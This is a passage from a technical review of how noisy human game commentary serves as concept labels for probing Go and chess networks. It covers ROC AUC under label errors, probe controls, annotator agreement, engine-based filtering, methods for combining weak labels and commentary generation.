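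One network learned to imitate the players in 228,000 games and reached a rating of 1 kyu on the Online Go Server, the level of a strong amateur. The other, the open-source network ELF OpenGo, learned by playing against itself, much like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. ELF OpenGo is much stronger than the first network, although Tomlin and colleagues warn that its published rating is inflated.

The researchers ran the commented positions through both networks without changing their weights. At every layer they trained a separate probe for each of 94 labels: 30 Go keywords, 60 control words, and four rule labels for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. They also trained probes on the raw board, which they call layer 0. All the probes use logistic regression, the standard way to fit the weights of a linear probe to yes-or-no labels.

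Each probe's score comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains the probe on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. The reported score is the average of the ten ROC AUCs at the layer where that average was highest. Choosing the best layer inflates the score a little, but the effect should be small for words with thousands of mentions.

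The rule labels averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in the self-play network. The keywords averaged only 0.68 and 0.70.

| Keyword | Imitation | Self-play | Keyword | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | Hane | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | Overplay | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
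| Base | 0.76 | 0.77 | Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Moyo | 0.74 | 0.77 | Aji | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 | Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Reading | 0.72 | 0.70 | Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 | Life | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Thickness | 0.70 | 0.74 | Connected | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Invasion | 0.70 | 0.72 | Me | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 | Down | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | Point | 0.59 | 0.61 |
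| Gote | 0.67 | 0.69 | Force | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Tenuki | 0.66 | 0.68 | Up | 0.56 | 0.58 |

As you'd expect, probes do worst on words with a common everyday meaning, such as "force" and "up". They do only slightly better on sente, the kind of concept for which comment labels are most needed.

The three highest-scoring keywords belong mainly to the opening. A pincer is an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, joseki are standard corner sequences, and fuseki is the opening itself. A probe could predict these words fairly well by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Suppose reviewers comment evenly across a 200-move game and use some rare word at random, but only in comments on the first 50 moves. A probe that gives emptier boards higher scores would rank comments with the word above the 75% of other comments that come later, and would do no better than chance against the remaining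 25%. Its ROC AUC would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, which is about the score for joseki and fuseki.

The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97 across words. Since the networks differ greatly in strength and training, the scores probably depend more on the words and the labels than on what each network has learned. The self-play network scores higher on ko, eye, atari and overplay. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the networks' inputs encode ko and liberties differently. That is consistent with the result for ko, but the imitation network receives liberties directly and still does worse on atari. The history in the self-play network's input may matter more, because it shows which stone was played last, and reviewers usually comment on that move.

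### Predictable words that aren't concepts

The control words test whether probes can predict just any word. Half are the most frequent words in the comments, and the other half match the keywords in frequency. The probes predicted the keywords significantly better than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), so they pick up something connected with Go terms.

But one control word, "opponents", had a ROC AUC of 0.85 in the imitation network and 0.89 in the self-play network, the latter higher than every keyword except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues count a feature as represented if its ROC AUC is high, and by that standard the self-play network represents "opponents" far better than sente. Their explanation is that such words probably correlate with certain Go concepts. The score could also come from a stock phrase that some reviewers use at a particular stage of the game. Either way, the probe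 would predict the word without the network having a corresponding concept.

Tomlin and colleagues also probed a network with the same architecture as the imitation network but random weights. Even a random network preserves a lot of information about the board, so this baseline shows how much the training added. Keywords were significantly more predictable from the trained network (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), but a p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. The value is also oddly small. If it comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they used for the control words, 30 keywords could not give a value below about 10⁻⁹. The comparison may have included the control words or counted the ten folds separately. Tomlin and colleagues did not run this baseline for the self-play network.

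The rule labels were easiest to predict from early layers, while keyword scores usually peaked in the middle to late layers and, in the self-play network, declined again at the end. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract patterns than rules can capture. They may be right, but later layers are also closer to the network's choice of move and, in the self-play network, to its prediction of the result. If reviewers choose words partly because they know who won, that could explain a late peak.

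### How label errors shrink a score

ROC AUC compares a random position labeled positive with a random position labeled negative. Let a be the share of labeled positives that are false mentions, and b the share of labeled negatives that are omitted mentions. If the errors are random, a false mention is a typical position without the concept, and an omitted mention is a typical position with it. Each pair then falls into one of four cases:

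| Which position really has the concept | Share of pairs | Chance that the labeled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labeled positive | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUC |
| Only the labeled negative | ab | 1 − true AUC |
| Both | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Neither | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that label errors shrink the distance between a probe's AUC and 0.5 by a factor of 1 − a − b, where a is the share of positive labels that are wrong and b is the share of negative labels that are wrong. This holds for any method of scoring. If a probe's true AUC is 0.95 and the labels have a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the measured AUC is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.225, or about 0.75. Even a perfect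 probe would score only 0.775 on these labels.

We can solve the formula for a + b using the Go networks' average scores. If the keyword probes were really as good as the rule-label probes, the imitation network's score would have shrunk from 0.46 above chance to 0.18 above chance, which requires a + b = 1 − 0.18/0.46, or about 0.61. For the self-play network, a + b would be about 0.58.

Errors this large are more plausible for common concepts than for rare ones. Reviewers use even the most frequent terms in only about 3% of comments, so almost all positions are labeled negative, and b is close to the share of all positions that contain the concept without a mention. If half of all positions contain an eye and reviewers rarely mention it, b is almost 0.5. But if a concept occurs in only 5% of positions, b can't be much more than 0.05, and more than half of the mentions would have to be false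 for the errors to be this large.

Omissions may therefore lower the measured AUC less than their number suggests. In the earlier atari example, 200 of 1,000 positions contained an atari and reviewers mentioned only 28 of them. If they chose the 28 at random, b would be 172/972, or 0.18, and a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.87. Adding the 48 false mentions from the same example raises a to 0.63 and lowers the measured AUC to 0.58.

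### Why the estimate of 0.6 is rough

The keywords and rule labels mostly cover different concepts, and sente may be harder than a wall to read from a network. But three concepts have both kinds of label: eyes, walls and cuts. Their keywords average 0.67 in the imitation network and 0.71 in the self-play network, about the same as the full list of keywords. Ladders have by far the lowest scores among the rule labels, so the rule labels for eyes, walls and cuts must average more than 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in the self-play network. The gap between keywords and rule labels is therefore at least as large when the concepts match.

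The two kinds of label may still define different tasks, because the rules for cuts and ladders label individual points on the board, while a keyword labels the whole position. Deciding whether Black can cut at a given point could be much easier than deciding whether any cut on the board is worth discussing, particularly if most points are obvious negatives.

A single error rate also can't fit all the keywords. With a + b at 0.6, a perfect probe would score only 0.70, but the probes for 12 keywords score higher than that in the self-play network. If the errors for "pincer" were random, a + b could be at most 0.18. Either reviewers are very reliable about pincers, or the probe is also predicting some of their errors.

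Predictable labeling errors can raise a probe's measured AUC as well as lower it. Suppose a set of 1,000 positions contains 50 easy cases of some concept and 50 hard ones. A probe always scores the easy cases above positions without the concept, scores the hard cases above those positions 70% of the time, and scores an easy case above a hard one 95% of the time. Its true AUC is 0.85. Now suppose reviewers mention the concept in half of the 100 cases and never where it is absent.

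| Cases that reviewers mention | Measured AUC |
|---|---|
| A random half | 0.83 |
| Only the easy ones | 1.00 |
| Only the hard ones | 0.67 |

All three rows have the same values of a and b, but the formula is correct only for the first. Reviewers who skip every obvious atari are closer to the last row, and weak reviewers who notice only glaring examples are closer to the middle one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies this kind of error, which varies from example to example.

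Atari, where a group has only one liberty, gives the best evidence that the labels are responsible for much of the gap. The imitation network's input already sorts the stones by color and number of liberties, so atari is probably easy to read from the input alone. The probe for the word "atari" still scores only 0.69, which is hard to attribute to the network.

### Training on the same labels

The formula covers only the measurement of a finished probe, but training on noisy labels can also make the probe itself worse. In theory, a sufficiently flexible classifier can still learn the right ranking from labels with random errors, but it needs more data as a + b approaches 1. Menon and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive training labels and 40% of the negative ones, then tested on correct labels. ROC AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam-filtering dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten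 digits. These small losses suggest that correcting the test labels matters more than correcting the training labels when errors are random and data are plentiful.

A linear probe is not very flexible, however, and logistic regression has a weakness of its own. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that the effects of random errors cancel out in training if the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, satisfies

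ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K,

where z is the difference between two scores and K is a constant. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), doesn't satisfy this, because the sum grows as z moves away from zero. A classifier trained with it on noisy labels can therefore end up ranking examples differently from one trained on correct labels. In their experiments, losses that met the condition did significantly better on noisy labels than many common losses that didn't. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) applies the same result to documents labeled by keywords, which is close to the situation with Go comments. So the keyword probes may be somewhat worse than they could be, as well as underrated by their test labels.

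### Controls for a comment-label probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the positions and train the probe again. Its ROC AUC on unseen positions should then be about 0.5, and anything much higher points to a mistake in the procedure. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) used a shuffled control with a small language model trained on Go positions and reviewers' comments. The task was to predict KataGo's win rate, in ten ranges, from the model's activations over the comment. Accuracy was 81.1% with the real labels and 16.0% with shuffled ones. This comparison slightly exaggerates the result, because 56% of the positions fall into the two extreme ranges, so always guessing the more common of these would be right at least 28% of the time.

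Shuffling the labels removes every connection between them and the board, including uninteresting ones like the stage of the game. It is therefore very easy to score well above the shuffled control, and a probe for "opponents" would do so.

A probe trained on the raw board shows how much of the score can be achieved without the network. For example, a linear probe can count the stones on the raw board, which may be enough to predict "fuseki". Tomlin and colleagues ran this baseline and plotted the results by layer, but they didn't report its average score in the text or tables. The late peaks show that the networks' own layers usually do better than the raw board, but judging what the network contributes requires knowing how much better.

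A researcher can control for the stage of the game by comparing positives only with negatives from about the same move number. In the example of the rare opening word, the stone-counting probe would fall from 0.875 to about 0.5 if it were tested within narrow ranges of move numbers in the first 50 moves. If the "pincer" probe kept most of its 0.91 under this test, it would have to be using something more specific than how empty the board is.

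The test positions should also come from different games than the training positions. Each game has dozens of comments, and consecutive positions differ by only a stone or so. If the ten folds divide the comments at random, the comment just before a test comment has a 90% chance of being in the training data, and the two are often about the same fight. Tomlin and colleagues don't say whether they kept games together. Separating the reviewers as well would be even better, since their choice of words varies with the strength of the players they review.

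Look-alike positions help rule out shortcuts that these controls miss. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests proposed explanations of a good chess move on "nearby negatives", which start with the same line of play but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. One proposed explanation, that Black has a pawn on d6, correctly separated the original good and bad positions but also held in the nearby negatives, so it did not explain why Black stood better.

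Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with atari. They fine-tuned LoGos, a language model for Go, on 9,398 examples from the comments that Tomlin and colleagues collected, with added rule labels and KataGo win rates. LoGos correctly classified ordinary moves elsewhere on the board as not atari 92% of the time. When the researchers moved one stone to remove an atari, it correctly classified the altered position only 40% of the time, and it got both the original and altered positions right in 14.6% of cases. Testing only on ordinary negatives would have hidden most of this failure. Although LoGos isn't a policy network, the same pairs of positions would work as a test for a probe.

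### Estimating the errors by hand

The only dependable way to estimate a and b, as with the rate of mention, is to have strong players label a sample of positions, some with mentions of the concept and some without. The players should judge each position without reading the comment, because they may otherwise just agree with it.

The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the players check 200 positions of each kind and find 40 false mentions and 50 omitted ones, which gives the estimates a = 0.20 and b = 0.25. With a measured AUC of 0.75, the corrected value is 0.95, but chance variation in the two samples alone means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 1. A researcher could instead test the probe on the players' labels, which avoids the formula and its assumption of random errors. The positions would then need weighting to restore the normal proportion of mentions.

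Menon and colleagues describe a way to estimate the error rates without hand labels. If some positions certainly contain the concept and errors are random, the highest probability of a mention that a classifier predicts should equal the rate at which commentators mention the concept when it is present. A highest prediction of 0.14 would mean that commentators fail to mention the concept in 86% of the positions that contain it. The method needs a flexible classifier, so it is unsuitable for the usual linear probe. Menon and colleagues warn that a linear logistic model can predict probabilities close to 1 however noisy the labels are.

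Players will disagree about whether a position shows pressure. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives a way to estimate the highest ROC AUC that any classifier could achieve when the labels are uncertain. To apply it to pressure, a researcher would ask several players about each position and use the share who say yes to estimate the probability of a yes. Part of the error in the estimated maximum AUC shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per position, so halving that part takes four times as many players. If the maximum were 0.80, a probe that scored 0.75 would be doing well.

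### Whether the network uses the concept

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with behavioral tests on a self-taught Hex network to find out whether it could act on a concept as well as encode it. They examined the network at 21 stages of its training.

They studied nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a bridge, for instance, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. As a control, they trained new probes on boards whose cells had been rearranged in a consistent way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. They report selectivity, which is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's. The control probe also did well on ladder patterns, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements. Selectivity for ladders was therefore low, though accuracy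 alone would have made the network seem to represent them much better.

For the behavioral tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per pattern. On a board with a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the network loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the network could use all the helpful patterns to win. The search that AlphaZero-style programs run on top of the network began to improve first, then the network's own behavior, then its probe scores. The researchers think the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them by copying the search's choices.

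The results were different for dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect who wins, whoever fills them, so playing in one wastes a move. Probes could detect dead cells, though less well than most other patterns, and the fully trained network still played in them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that avoiding a wasted move doesn't help the network when the move doesn't change who wins. A network may therefore encode a concept but fail the behavioral test because it can win without using the concept.

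They also acknowledge two limits. The network could pass all the tests of helpful patterns by doing something more general, such as blocking a chain that is about to win. They also didn't show that failing to recognize a pattern on a given board causes the network to play the wrong move there. A causal test would be to change the network's activations and check whether its moves change. Ananthula and Kumarappan did something similar with language models on an artificial task. They replaced a model's early activations over an explanation with those from another example. The model's final answer changed in 73–89% of cases if they had trained the activations to carry the answer, and in 31% if they hadn't.

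Nobody appears to have run either kind of test on concepts from game comments. Atari would be a reasonable place to start, because a researcher can build positions in which answering the atari is clearly right. For pressure, it isn't obvious what a network should do differently. One option is to look at which moves the network favors across many positions, instead of checking for one correct reply. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this with Stockfish 8's concepts, by measuring how much the moves favored at each layer of a chess network would raise or lower values such as king safety. But this method needs a number for each concept before and after the move, which comments don't provide.

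### Later studies

Later work on chess networks has mostly used other labels. Several studies train sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations x at one layer as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, fᵢ is how active it is, and only a few features are active at once. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied this to networks trained on chess and Othello, using board properties that linear probes could already read accurately. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves at different skill levels, and tracked the best ROC AUC that any single feature achieved for each of 93 labeled chess concepts.

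Repeating this with comment labels can make the best feature look better than it is, because it is chosen from so many. The autoencoders in *Playing Dumb* have 16,384 features each. If a comment keyword had only 100 positive positions, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would typically reach about 0.61 by chance, close to the Go probes' score for sente. Choosing the feature on one set of games and scoring it on another removes this bias.

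*Chessformer* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It extracted 8,192 features from the chess network Maia-3, examined the positions where a sample of them were most active, and described what those positions seemed to have in common. Comments could help with this last step. If reviewers used "pressure" unusually often about the positions that activate a feature, that would suggest a name for it, and nobody would have to label the positions where reviewers said nothing. The researcher would still have to check that the word didn't just mark a stage of the game or a favorite phrase of one reviewer.

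## Checking, filtering and combining noisy labels

Researchers can clean comment labels by having people check them, by deleting comments that an engine contradicts, or by combining comments with other sources. For a concept like pressure, a clean label should match what strong players would say about the position. But strong players often disagree, which limits how good any label can be.

### How often players agree

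Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five chess players to judge 250 comments each, five for each of 50 moves. For each move, a human annotator wrote one comment and computer systems produced the other four. Among other things, the players rated whether a comment was correct, whether it kept to what was relevant to the move, and whether it covered the important points.

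The share of cases in which two people agree can be misleading, because they sometimes agree by chance. Two players who each call 90% of comments correct without reading them will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people use each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Cohen's kappa compares two people, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups.

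Kim, Goh and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa from how the players ranked the five comments on each move. Kappa was 0.54 for correctness, meaning agreement on which comments are more correct, but only about 0.24 for relevance and for completeness. The low figure for completeness is a problem for finding omitted mentions, since players have to agree on what a comment should have included.

Hebbar and colleagues had four players check 50 atomic claims from computer-written commentary, with an engine's analysis on the screen. Pairs of players agreed on 73% to 91% of the claims, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.285. Much of this gap comes from the sample, because the researchers took 70% of it from claims that a language model had already rejected. Most of the claims were therefore probably false, so players would often have agreed by chance. If the average agreement was about 80%, a kappa of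 0.285 implies chance agreement of about 72%, which is what you'd get if the players called 83% of the claims incorrect. With an even split between correct and incorrect, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

For 25 positions, two of these players also judged how many of an expert's points a computer-written comment covered. Their scores correlated at 0.835, so they largely agreed on which comments covered more.

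Titled players agreed less often about explanations. For *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 15 titled players chose the better of two explanations for why one position was better than another. When two players judged the same question, they made the same choice 63% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, so kappa is about 0.26.

None of these studies had people judge whether a position contains a concept. A player might reject a comment about pressure because it is irrelevant to the move, even though the pressure is real. Agreement on concept labels could be higher or lower than any of these figures, though the results for correctness and relevance suggest it would be higher for pins than for pressure.

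Agreement also gives a rough idea of how reliable one player's label is. Suppose each player gives the right answer with probability q, and players make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = q² + (1 − q)².

If players agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75% of the time, so even a perfect probe would match one player's labels only about 75% of the time. The majority of three such players would be right 85% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. But this calculation assumes there is a right answer. Players who disagree about whether a rook puts pressure on a well-defended pawn may simply use the word differently, and asking more of them would only show which use is more common.

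### Deleting comments that an engine contradicts

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, filtered human commentary before training a language model to write its own. They collected about 25,000 annotations from chess books and online sources, removed some with text patterns and a language model, and discarded any that contradicted an engine, such as one that praised a blunder. About 10,000 remained. They don't report how many of the roughly 15,000 removed annotations contradicted the engine, so the figures don't show how often annotators are wrong.

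They then split each annotation into claims and dropped annotations with only one claim, which left 5,000. This filter doesn't check accuracy. It makes sense for training a model to write detailed commentary, but it would be a poor way to select labels, because a short comment like "White is under pressure" may be the clearest label available. Finally, a language model rewrote the claims as fluent commentary, so a keyword search of the rewritten text would partly pick up that model's choice of words.

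To compare a comment with an engine, a researcher has to decide how bad a move must be before praise for it counts as an error. A fixed loss in centipawns doesn't work well, because the same loss matters much more in a level position than in one that is already winning. Hebbar and colleagues use a formula from Lichess that turns an engine score of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

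W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A player who goes from 0 to −300 loses 25 percentage points, while one who goes from +800 to +500 loses only 9. Lichess's thresholds for games classify a move that loses up to 10 points as good, 10 to 20 as an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 as a mistake and more than 30 as a blunder, so the first player's move is a mistake and the second player's is good.

When Hebbar and colleagues score a commentary's judgment of a move, they leave out inaccuracies, which make up 60 of their 325 positions. People routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons. For instance, a move that is slightly worse against perfect play may give a human opponent harder problems. A filter that deleted every comment that contradicts the engine would lose some of these sound judgments.

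An engine filter does little about hindsight bias, but it should work fairly well against outcome bias because the engine's score doesn't depend on who won the game.

The filter can also delete correct labels. Suppose an annotator writes "an excellent move that keeps White under pressure", and the engine rates the move a mistake. White may still be under pressure, even though the praise is wrong. Annotators probably misjudge moves most often in complicated positions, so a filter that discards whole comments may remove many of the positions where pressure is most common. Discarding only the claim that the engine contradicts would be better.

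An engine filter can at best reduce false mentions, because deleting comments can't restore anything that commentators left out.

### Claims that experts have checked

Hebbar and colleagues took their expert-verified claims from annotations of six textbook games and of games from the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides the challenger for the world championship. They rejected positions where the annotator offered no concrete analysis.

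In one example, Black gives check by moving the queen to h4. The verified claims are that the check forces White's king to g1, and that Black can then win White's queen by capturing on g2 with check. Both claims are specific enough to test on a board.

To check whether these lists leave out anything important, two players examined the claims for 25 positions. One rated the list fully complete for 23 positions (92%) and the other for 22 (88%). They rated the rest partly complete and usually added one point. With so few positions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 98%.

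The players also saw the existing list before judging whether anything was missing, which may have made it seem more complete than if they had written their own list first. They were looking for the most important observations about the move, so a list could pass without naming every concept in the position. So although a verified claim is good evidence that a concept is present, a list that omits the concept is only weak evidence that it is absent.

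The players found most of the lists complete, even though the extraction leaves out remarks like "creates pressure". They may not miss such remarks when the list gives the concrete facts behind them, or seeing a list of concrete facts may have led them to think only of more concrete facts.

Hebbar and colleagues built an automatic checker that a researcher might use instead of slow expert review. It is a language model that can consult an engine and test facts about the board, and it seems better at finding false claims than at confirming true ones. The four players agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. The second range is rough because the sample contained just 15 accepted claims and the researchers counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect.

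### Combining several weak sources

Combining several unreliable sources can produce a better label than any one of them alone. A label for the concept of pressure, for example, might combine a keyword in a comment, a language model's classification and the output of a program that examines the board.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* includes one such program, written by a language model. It can return true, for example, when the player to move has at least two pieces attacking squares around the enemy king and leads the opponent in both the number of such attacks and the number of weak squares under attack. The program rules out positions where the player is in check or behind by more than three pawns' worth of material. It doesn't have to capture exactly what players mean by pressure, as long as it is right more often than chance.

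Players could also help write these programs. The same paper describes BabbleLabble, a 2018 system in which a person explains why an example has a certain label, and software turns the explanation into a program that labels new examples. A player might explain that a pawn is under pressure because its only defender is pinned, and the resulting program could look for pawns in the same situation in thousands of other positions.

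The simplest principled way to combine such sources is to add up their evidence as log odds. The odds of a concept are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If source i is right with probability qᵢ, then

log odds after = log odds before + Σ ± log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)),

with a plus for each source that answers yes and a minus for each that answers no. Suppose the odds start out even, two sources with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 answer yes, and one with an accuracy of 0.8 answers no.

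| Accuracy | Answer | Multiplies the odds by | Adds to the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.6/0.4 = 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | −1.39 |

The log odds come to −0.13, so the odds are 0.875 and the probability is 0.875/1.875, or about 0.47. A majority vote would be yes, but the most accurate source narrowly outweighs the other two. The starting odds also matter a lot. If only 10% of positions have the concept, the same three answers give a probability of about 9%.

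A keyword search doesn't fit this rule because its accuracy differs between mentions and silence. If commentators mention a concept in 14% of the positions that contain it and 2% of those that don't, a mention multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.14/0.02 = 7. Silence multiplies them by 0.86/0.98, or 0.88, which barely changes them. A researcher who used one accuracy for both would give silence far too much weight.

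### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The log-odds rule requires an estimate of how accurate each source is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this without knowing the right answers. Their method starts with a guess at each label, such as the majority vote, and uses the guesses to estimate how often each source makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the labels from these error rates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

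This works because accurate sources tend to agree with each other. In the simple case where each source has one accuracy and errors are independent, let d = 2q − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two sources then agree with probability

½ + ½d₁d₂.

The three sources in the example have d values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The first and second agree on 54% of positions, the first and third on 62%, and the second and third on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products 0.08, 0.24 and 0.12. A researcher who knew only the agreement rates could calculate

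d₁² = (0.08 × 0.24) / 0.12 = 0.16,

which gives d₁ = 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.7 for the first source, without checking a single label. The one extra assumption is that the sources are better than guessing.

Snorkel, a system that Stanford researchers introduced in 2017, uses the same general idea to combine labels from many small programs. A program can abstain when it has no evidence, so a comment that doesn't mention a concept doesn't have to produce a negative label. Snorkel then trains an ordinary classifier on the combined labels and their probabilities.

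### When sources share their errors

The log-odds rule assumes that labelers' errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose two language models read the same engine output, and each is right about pressure 70% of the time. If both answer yes and their errors are independent, the rule gives a probability of 84%, starting from even odds. But if they always make the same mistakes, the second answer adds no information, and the probability is still 70%. If five such models all answered yes, the rule would give 99%, although the correct probability would still be 70%.

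Estimating the accuracies from agreement makes this worse. If the second source in the example were an exact copy of the first, the two would always agree with each other and would agree with the third 62% of the time, so the products would be 1, 0.24 and 0.24. The calculation would then give the first two sources an accuracy of 100% and the third 62%, when their true accuracies are 70% and 80%. The method would therefore overrule the most accurate source whenever it disagreed with the other two.

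Real sources are rarely exact copies of each other, but they can still share errors. Two annotators who write after the game both know who won, which can bias them in the same way. Comments filtered by an engine aren't independent of it, because the filter has removed the ones that disagreed with the engine. Snorkel can account for some of these dependencies, but the researcher has to identify them or have enough data to detect them. High agreement alone doesn't show that two sources share errors, since accurate sources also agree often.

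The error these sources are most likely to share is confusing pressure with winning. An annotator who knows that White lost is more likely to write that White was under pressure, and a language model given an engine score in Black's favor may write the same thing. The program that counts attacks around the king has a similar bias, because the method in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* keeps only programs that return true more often for winning players than for losing ones. Combining all three could produce a very confident "pressure" label that actually measures which side is better. Comparing the sources only on positions with even engine scores would remove much of this effect.

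### Puzzle themes on Lichess

Lichess combines labels from a program and from people in its puzzle collection, which had 5.42 million chess positions in October 2025. Lichess says it went through 300 million analyzed games, reexamined interesting positions with Stockfish, and automatically tagged the resulting puzzles with themes. Players' votes then refine the tags. According to Lichess' *New puzzles are here*, the site asks players to vote on each puzzle and its theme after they finish it.

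According to a forum answer in *What is that thing that shows the puzzle themes*, some themes have a lock symbol because the program assigned them when it generated the puzzle, and players can't change them by voting. Locking a theme is reasonable if the program can compute it exactly.

The votes on the other themes aren't independent of the program, because players see its tags when they vote. A player may approve a theme they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Players have also just worked through the solution, so they may miss themes that matter only in other lines of play.

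*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* uses these themes as its source of chess concepts and describes them as accurate. They may well be, at least for forks and rook endgames, but puzzles are an unusual sample of positions because most have a specific solution for the player to find. A probe trained on them might detect that a solution exists rather than detect the theme.

### Which labels get cleaner

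All this suggests that cleaning the labels helps most with concepts we could label without commentary. An engine can refute "this is a blunder" by showing that the move loses nothing, but no engine output directly contradicts "this builds pressure". The tools Hebbar and colleagues gave their checker show how much a program can test.

| Claim | What a program can test | What the test can establish |
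|---|---|---|
| "This is a blunder" | The drop in the chance of winning | True or false, except near the cutoff |
| "The knight is pinned" | The pieces along a line | True or false |
| "Black threatens the c-pawn" | Whether the capture is legal and what it gains | True or false, given a definition of a threat |
| "Black has pressure on the c-file" | Open lines, attackers and defenders | Sometimes false, but not true |

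The checker's instructions reflect this difference. The checker may reject a claim only if a tool's output directly contradicts it. It must mark a strategic claim that it can't test as unverifiable, which excludes the claim from the accuracy score.

Tools can still catch some false mentions of strategic concepts. In one example, a commentary claims that a queen move prepares to infiltrate Black's position along the e-file. A tool shows that a black pawn on e5 blocks the file, so the checker rejects the claim. A researcher could test pressure similarly by rejecting "pressure on the c-file" if no black piece attacks anything there. This test would never confirm that pressure exists, but it would remove the most obvious errors.

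Using board tests to remove false mentions would probably bring a modest benefit. In the earlier example, 20% of positive labels were false mentions and 25% of negative labels were omissions, so a probe with a true ROC AUC of 0.95 had a measured score of 0.75. If board tests removed half of the false mentions, the remaining ones would make up 11% of positive labels and the measured score would rise to 0.79. Removing all the false mentions would raise it only to 0.84, because the omissions would remain.

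A program that can check every comment label for pins and blunders can also label the positions without the comments. The comments would still show which pins people find worth mentioning, but a researcher who only wants to know whether a network represents pins would do better to use the program's labels.

The puzzle collections show how much harder it is to label concepts that programs can't test. *Open sourced positional puzzles* was meant to provide puzzles whose best moves are positional rather than tactical, sorted by theme, because there were far fewer of these than tactical puzzles. Three very strong players helped its creator search part of the Lichess database, and he published 2,200 positions. Lichess has about 2,500 times as many puzzles with automatic tags.

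## Commentary generated from engine and probe outputs

People are slow to label strategic concepts, and programs can't confirm them. Another option is to have a language model write commentary from an engine's output and then extract labels from the text. This could avoid many of the omissions in human commentary, because the model can comment on every position, and much of the hindsight bias, if its input leaves out the game's result. But a language model can write plausible chess commentary without understanding the position, so the quality of the commentary depends heavily on the engine output it receives.

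### Early systems

Jhamtani and colleagues gave their text generator the board, the move, and features from an outside engine, such as threats and scores. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* replaced the outside engine with a neural network that learned to play and to support commentary at the same time. The network first trained on 36 million moves from games between players rated at least 2,000, and then on games against itself. In training, it minimized

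−log p(M | B) + (v − v′)²,

where p(M | B) is the probability it gives to the move M played on board B, v is its predicted winning rate, and v′ is the actual result. When the researchers added the text generator, they also penalized the network for comments that didn't match the human ones.

The generator receives different information for each category of comment. For a comment on move quality, it gets the network's activations before and after the move and the change in predicted winning rate. For a comparison, it gets the move played and the move the network rates highest. For a comment on planning, the network continues the game against itself, and the generator describes those moves.

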